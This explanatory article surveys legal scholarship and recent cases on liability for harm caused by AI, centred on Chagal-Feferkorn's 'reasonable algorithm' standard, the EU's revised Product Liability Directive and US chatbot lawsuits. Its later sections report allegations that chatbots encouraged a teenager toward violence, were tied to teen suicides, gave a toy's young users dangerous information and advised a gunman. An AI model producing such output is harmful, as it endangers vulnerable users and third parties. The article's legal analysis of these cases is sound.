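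A reasonable algorithm standard might fill part of this gap. The patient could claim against the company by arguing that the software's advice was unreasonable, even if the radiologist was right to trust it. But this wouldn't help if the error was one that a good system will inevitably make sometimes, because the algorithm's advice and the radiologist's reliance on it would both be reasonable.

### Looking at the people who built it

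Choi's objection applies to anyone who judges the machine itself, whether as a kind of person or as a defective product. Either way, the court treats the system as a black box and pays little attention to the people who made it. He thinks this shortcut is least helpful when the causes of a failure are complex or counterintuitive, as they often are with deep neural networks.

He would examine the modelers' work instead. Modelers choose a learning algorithm and its initial settings, collect and clean the training data, and test the result. In the scan case, the court would ask whether the modelers included enough scans from patients in their forties, labeled those scans correctly, and tested the system on small tumors. This keeps the focus on human responsibility, which a verdict on the algorithm's "conduct" could obscure. It also brings back much of the expense and technical argument that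 a reasonableness standard was meant to avoid.

In ordinary negligence, the court compares the defendant's work with reasonable care, and a jury may decide that a whole industry has been too careless. In professional malpractice, the standard is customary care, so the jury may ask only whether the defendant departed from the accepted practices of the field. Choi reserves this more deferential rule for occupations that depend on subjective judgment, carry a high risk of bad outcomes and provide something vital to society.

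When he wrote in 2024, AI modeling fitted the third condition poorly because society did not yet depend on it as it depends on ordinary software. He therefore favored strict liability for the time being. As AI becomes essential, he would expect courts to move to the malpractice standard where experts disagree, and to ordinary reasonable care where they can agree on a baseline. The standard he would apply thus depends on when a case arises, which is awkward for a company planning a product but probably realistic.

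The law professor Frank Pasquale argues in Brookings' *When medical robots fail* that strict liability is more appropriate than negligence when AI replaces physicians entirely. This is almost the reverse of Chagal-Feferkorn's position, since the robo-doctor is her best candidate for treatment outside products liability. Pasquale wants to hold vendors accountable and support physicians' expertise, and he accepts that liability rules will influence which technologies the market produces. The 2019 article treats that influence as a danger, particularly if the machine would have been better than the physician. The two scholars disagree partly about how much society would lose if robot doctors arrived more slowly.

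Perhaps no single rule is right for all AI. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey observe that tort law has moved over centuries from many specialized rules toward a nearly uniform standard of care, but they argue that AI should have diverse rules. They oppose treating all AI as a product or all of it as a service subject to negligence. Chagal-Feferkorn's two proposals fit this view well, because she would keep the robot vacuum under products liability and apply reasonableness only to systems that are different enough from such products.

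Ramakrishnan would make negligence easier to prove by adapting a doctrine from products liability, which sometimes lets a victim rely on the malfunction itself as evidence of a defect. A victim could reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness if an AI model did something closely resembling a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safety. Such a rule might help the four patients with obvious tumors, but it would do less for those whose tumors were faint.

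### Equal rules and unequal lawsuits

Applying negligence to both people and machines would make the rules equal, but the results also depend on who sues and how judges react.

In a survey experiment that used autonomous vehicles as its example, victims were significantly more likely to sue an algorithmic actor than a human one, although both were subject to negligence. The likely cause is algorithm aversion, a distrust of decisions made by machines. However, *Sue an algorithm?* describes an experiment by the research organization RAND in which people appeared just as willing to sue over a machine's decision as over a person's. Its examples of harmful decisions are a rejected job application and a benefits claim wrongly flagged as fraud, and people may react differently when a car injures them.

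Judges do not seem to be neutral between self-driving and human-driven cars. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich tested how judges assign liability for accidents involving each, and they reported some of the results on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. In their first study, two-thirds of the judges who considered an autonomous vehicle put at least half of the fault on the car, compared with half of the judges who considered a human-driven one. Rachlinski and Wistrich concede that this difference might be reasonable, because an autonomous vehicle causes an accident when a team of expert engineers has planned poorly. On that reasoning, however, judges are assessing the engineers, whereas under a reasonable algorithm standard they would assess the car's turn.

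The second study's result is harder to defend. The judges had only to set compensation for a blameless pedestrian, and the injury was described in identical terms. They awarded an average of $340,000 when the car was autonomous and $243,000 when a person was driving, although a broken leg costs the same to treat in either case.

The two effects would compound each other. Suppose that human drivers and driverless cars each injure 100 people through equally unreasonable decisions, and that 30 victims of the human drivers and 40 victims of the cars sue and win. With those average awards, the human drivers or their insurers would pay about $7.3 million and the carmakers $13.6 million. The numbers of lawsuits are invented, but the example shows how a company could pay nearly twice as much for the same conduct under the same rule. If its cars were also safer than human drivers, the higher payments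 would have the chilling effect that Chagal-Feferkorn designed her standard to avoid.

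## Work in Ottawa, Tel Aviv and Florida, and her views on current law

After Haifa, Chagal-Feferkorn went to Canada, where by 2021 she was the Scotiabank Postdoctoral Fellow in AI and Regulation at the University of Ottawa's AI + Society Initiative. Her archived profile there lists liability for AI damage and two newer subjects: the admissibility of AI evidence in court, and how to teach lawyers and programmers to work together on designing more ethical systems. Admissibility, or whether a judge will let a party use something as evidence, also matters for liability, since the most detailed record of a driverless car's crash may come from the car's own software.

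She then returned to Israel as a senior research fellow at Tel Aviv University's Shamgar Center, where Elkin-Koren, her doctoral supervisor, was academic director. She also taught law at a college in Ramat Gan, where she was an assistant professor by August 2023. In 2025 she moved to the University of South Florida's Bellini College of Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity and Computing. According to USF, her courses include ethical issues in AI and professional conduct, and her research interests now include data governance and the risks of AI to children.

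### Lex AI

During her Ottawa years, Chagal-Feferkorn and Elkin-Koren wrote a paper on regulation, *Lex AI: Revisiting Private Ordering by Design* (2021), for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal. The title plays on "Lex Informatica", the legal scholar Joel Reidenberg's term for the way technical design can regulate people much as law does. For example, a website that cannot store visitors' addresses protects their privacy whether or not a statute requires it. Katyal (2022) explains in *Lex Reformatica*, her foreword to the same journal issue, that Reidenberg had in mind the medieval merchants who traded across borders under their own customs.

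Elkin-Koren and Chagal-Feferkorn use the term "Lex AI" for systems, such as personalized recommendations, that use data and predictions to guide people. They regard this as a form of governance because it creates norms and changes what users do. They argue that it is closer to public ordering than to private ordering, in which people make their own arrangements without the state, because a central process makes the decisions. It can look like private ordering at first because each recommendation seems to respond to what users want. It also isn't quite like government, because the predictions keep shifting with the data and are much harder to anticipate than a regulator's commands.

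Elkin-Koren and Chagal-Feferkorn warn that when predictions about what people want influence the data used for later predictions, those later predictions may not match people's true preferences. Suppose a video service fills a viewer's screen with cooking clips because she finished one. A month later her history is mostly cooking, and the service treats that as evidence of her taste, although she was choosing from what it had shown her. This problem weakens a common economic argument for leaving private arrangements alone, that the people involved chose them.

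They also see a challenge to democracy, because the norms are opaque and the public gets little chance to debate them. It may be impossible to check such a system before its release, because it keeps changing afterwards. They therefore want policymakers to treat Lex AI as an ecosystem in which many parties, some of them unidentified, affect what the system learns. Regulators would examine the data and the parties' interactions as well as the code. According to Katyal, they add that the involvement of many parties should not shield anyone from liability for design and deployment choices. A court would still have the difficult job of deciding which of the parties should pay damages.

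### Teaching lawyers and data scientists together

Hod, Chagal-Feferkorn and colleagues (2022), in *Data science meets law*, describe a course they built for data science students and law students. They begin with an imaginary social media company whose lawyer asks the data science team to balance the removal of inciting posts against free speech. The team reports that its algorithm removes 90% of inciting posts and 20% of what it removes is harmless. If users wrote 1,000 inciting posts, the algorithm would remove 900 of them along with 225 harmless ones.

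The lawyer complains about the harmless posts, so the team changes the threshold. The algorithm then takes down 700 inciting posts and only about 37 harmless ones, and she complains about the incitement it leaves up. She hadn't understood that reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. The data scientists had labeled their training examples using too simple a definition of incitement, which she could have corrected at the start.

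The course first ran online in May 2020, with about 20 students from each discipline and six four-hour sessions. Mixed teams worked on problems that neither discipline could solve alone. In a class on driverless cars, they argued about who was at fault, which required examining a model that recognized traffic signs and finding out whether its training had covered all weather conditions. Choi wants courts to ask a similar question about the people who build AI. In a class on hiring software, the data science students suggested measures of fairness such as equal rates of false positives, while the law students asked whether an applicant would have got a different result if a sensitive attribute had been different. They concluded that numbers alone could not capture fairness.

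The students found the course hard. One data scientist considered dropping out because he couldn't argue like the lawyers, and a top law student said she had never been so frustrated. Still, 33 of the 35 students who answered a survey after the first course would recommend it. The survey can't show whether any of them later built safer systems. Later editions included students from Cornell Tech, Boston University and Bocconi University. The instructors share their materials through Teaching Responsible AI Together, a community of educators and researchers.

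Chagal-Feferkorn and her colleagues adapted the method for policymakers. In August 2023 they held a two-day workshop at the US Congress. *Operationalizing Responsible AI* (2023), by Responsible AI, Law, Ethics & Society, describes the workshop. Participants needed no technical background. They worked through the trade-offs in an AI system for social services, built applications on generative AI models, and designed a content moderation system. That November the team took a shorter version to Geneva for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online. Chagal-Feferkorn has also given workshops at the German Foreign Office and the Linux Foundation, and co-founded Praxif.ai, which trains government and industry partners in responsible AI.

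### A coffee machine or a physician

In a 2026 interview with John Dudley of USF's communications office, *Laws must keep up with fast-moving AI*, Chagal-Feferkorn returns to the question in her 2019 title. She says that AI systems aren't people, but they also don't act exactly as directed, and nobody can always predict or explain what they do. The question is whether courts should apply products liability to them, as they would to a coffee machine, or treat them as something closer to people and apply negligence.

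The second option can mean asking whether the AI itself was negligent, and she repeats her comparison with a hospital and its physician. She grants that this may sound like science fiction but points out that American plaintiffs have already alleged that an autonomous vehicle was negligent in turning one way rather than the other, though no court had ruled on the point. A motorcyclist made a similar claim in *Nilsson v. General Motors*, a 2018 suit over a collision with a self-driving car in San Francisco, and the parties settled.

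She doesn't choose between the two in the interview. Whichever framework courts use, she wants it to encourage precautions without a chilling effect on technology. She is fairly hopeful, because the law is changing quickly and finding good rules may not take much trial and error.

She mentions regulatory sandboxes as an interim option. In these controlled settings, companies and officials test a new technology together, sometimes with exemptions from existing law. She thinks such collaboration might produce solutions sooner than legislation would. Utah's agreement with Nolla Health is similar, though it leaves unclear what remedy an injured patient would have.

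She also wants lawyers and engineers to work together before anyone builds a system, because preventing an injury is better than litigating it. This collaboration mattered less when software helped people with narrow tasks whose legal consequences they already understood. Now that AI helps make decisions, or makes them itself, she wants engineers to learn to spot legal and ethical problems, and lawyers to learn how a vague policy becomes code. This proposal is slightly in tension with *Lex AI*, because if a system keeps changing with its data, the lawyer who helped design it will have to keep reviewing it.

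### Stricter rules for children

Chagal-Feferkorn thinks a lenient approach may be right for some AI harms because it encourages innovation. She takes a different view of harm to young users, and gives Dudley three reasons: the potential victims are children, the harm includes self-harm and long-term damage to mental health, and the problem could affect every child in the nation. She mentions lawsuits and media reports alleging that AI companions were involved in the suicides of several teenagers, and a Texas suit alleging that a chatbot suggested to a teenager that killing his parents was a reasonable response to limits on his phone time. She also worries about loneliness, weaker social skills and the amount of information companies collect.

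This is consistent with her general concern about chilling effects, because her three reasons all strengthen the case for safety. Society also loses much less if a talking toy reaches the shops six months late than if an excellent robo-doctor reaches hospitals late. Her third reason is probably the weakest, since it concerns how many children AI could reach, and most of them may come to no harm.

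The measures she suggests are also quite modest. A company could have to block certain content, intervene when a user expresses thoughts of self-harm, and remind users that they are talking to a machine. Some states have passed rules like these. Because a company knows in advance what such rules require, it can estimate the cost of complying much more easily than the cost of an unpredictable lawsuit, which should limit the chilling effect.

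She had made a similar argument about toys before the 2025 holidays. According to FOX 13's *AI experts warn parents about risks hidden in AI-powered toys* (2025), researchers from the U.S. PIRG Education Fund tested a talking teddy bear called Kumma, which discussed sexual topics and told them where to find knives, pills and matches. Its maker suspended sales. Chagal-Feferkorn said that large language models sometimes give bad answers that nobody intended and that the toy "lacks human discretion", rather than blaming a lack of expertise in children. She didn't tell parents to avoid such toys, but advised them to limit playing time and stay in the room, partly because a child alone with the toy might reveal the family's address or when the parents are out.

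She added that the risks were probably greater than the average buyer would know. A hidden danger like that could support a claim of failure to warn. The maker of a talking bear can foresee that some of the bear's answers will be unsuitable, and it can block whole topics. So a toy like this looks like a reasonable candidate for products liability, even though its maker can't predict every answer.

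### The new European rules

The European Union has gone a long way toward treating AI as an ordinary product. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024 to replace a 1985 law, expressly makes software a product, including AI systems, whether it comes inside a device or runs on a remote server. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. The directive also distinguishes software from information, so the content of an e-book is not a product. It may be hard to say whether a chatbot's bad advice should be treated as software or as information.

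Liability is strict, but the victim must prove damage, a defect, and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider the product's ability to keep learning after its release. The manufacturer remains responsible for defects caused by its own later updates or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

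Several provisions deal with the expense of proving a claim, which worried Chagal-Feferkorn in 2019. If a victim presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or causal link that the victim has shown to be likely, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A patient suing over a missed tumor might therefore need less expert testimony than she would in an American design-defect case.

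The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological injury, property damage, and the loss or corruption of data, and only when individuals suffer them. It excludes property and data used only for professional purposes, as well as claims based solely on discrimination, a breach of privacy or a purely financial loss. Someone whom an algorithm wrongly rejects for a job would therefore have to rely on another law. Chagal-Feferkorn refers to this limit when she tells Dudley that the directive takes the products approach for "specific types of harms and usages".

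The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and the old directive continues to govern earlier ones. As of early December 2026, therefore, no court has applied the new rules to an AI accident. When one does, it may face the familiar question of whether a patient has a right to expect software that reads lung scans to be as safe as a radiologist, or safer. Under the new rules, the existence of a better product does not by itself make another one defective, so a rival program that finds more tumors would not settle the question.

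The European Commission had also proposed a directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. So victims claiming negligence in Europe must still rely mainly on national law.

### Chatbots and platforms in American courts

American law has moved in the same direction, but less evenly. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking with chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in the conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, which the First Amendment might have protected. The company and its co-defendant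 Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so the ruling never reached an appeals court.

The distinction between design and expression will be hard to apply, because a chatbot's designers shape its conversation. Middle Tennessee State University's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* discusses the 1991 mushroom encyclopedia case and argues that allowing liability to users who research practical topics would break with free speech tradition. But it concedes that a system may be a search engine in one exchange and a companion or an agent in another, and that the First Amendment may not apply to all of these in the same way.

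A Los Angeles case reached a similar result in a different way. A young woman blamed her mental health problems on features that, she said, had made social media addictive to her as a child. In 2023, the judge overseeing the California litigation had dismissed products liability claims against the platforms, finding that the doctrine did not fit them well, but had let negligence claims continue. The trial still centered on the platforms' design, and in March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages.

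That verdict does not quite support the person side of Chagal-Feferkorn's question. The jury judged how the companies had behaved when they designed and ran their platforms, not whether an algorithm had acted reasonably when it chose a particular video for a particular girl, as her standard would require.

Martin (2026) reports in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* that the widow of one of the men killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI. She alleges that ChatGPT advised the accused gunman on how to carry out the attack. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and brought what Rinkerman (2026) calls the first state-led lawsuit against it. On local television that spring, Chagal-Feferkorn discussed the implications of a suit that a victim's family was planning.

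The widow's lawyers plead both negligence and defective design. According to News From The States, their complaint alleges that the conversations "would have led any thinking human to conclude" that the man was planning imminent harm, and that ChatGPT either "defectively failed to connect the dots" or was never properly designed to recognize the threat. The first allegation compares ChatGPT with a person, while the second treats it as a faulty product. A court could decide the case on the second alone, as the judge in *Garcia* might have done, without deciding whether a chatbot's answer can be unreasonable in the way a person's can.
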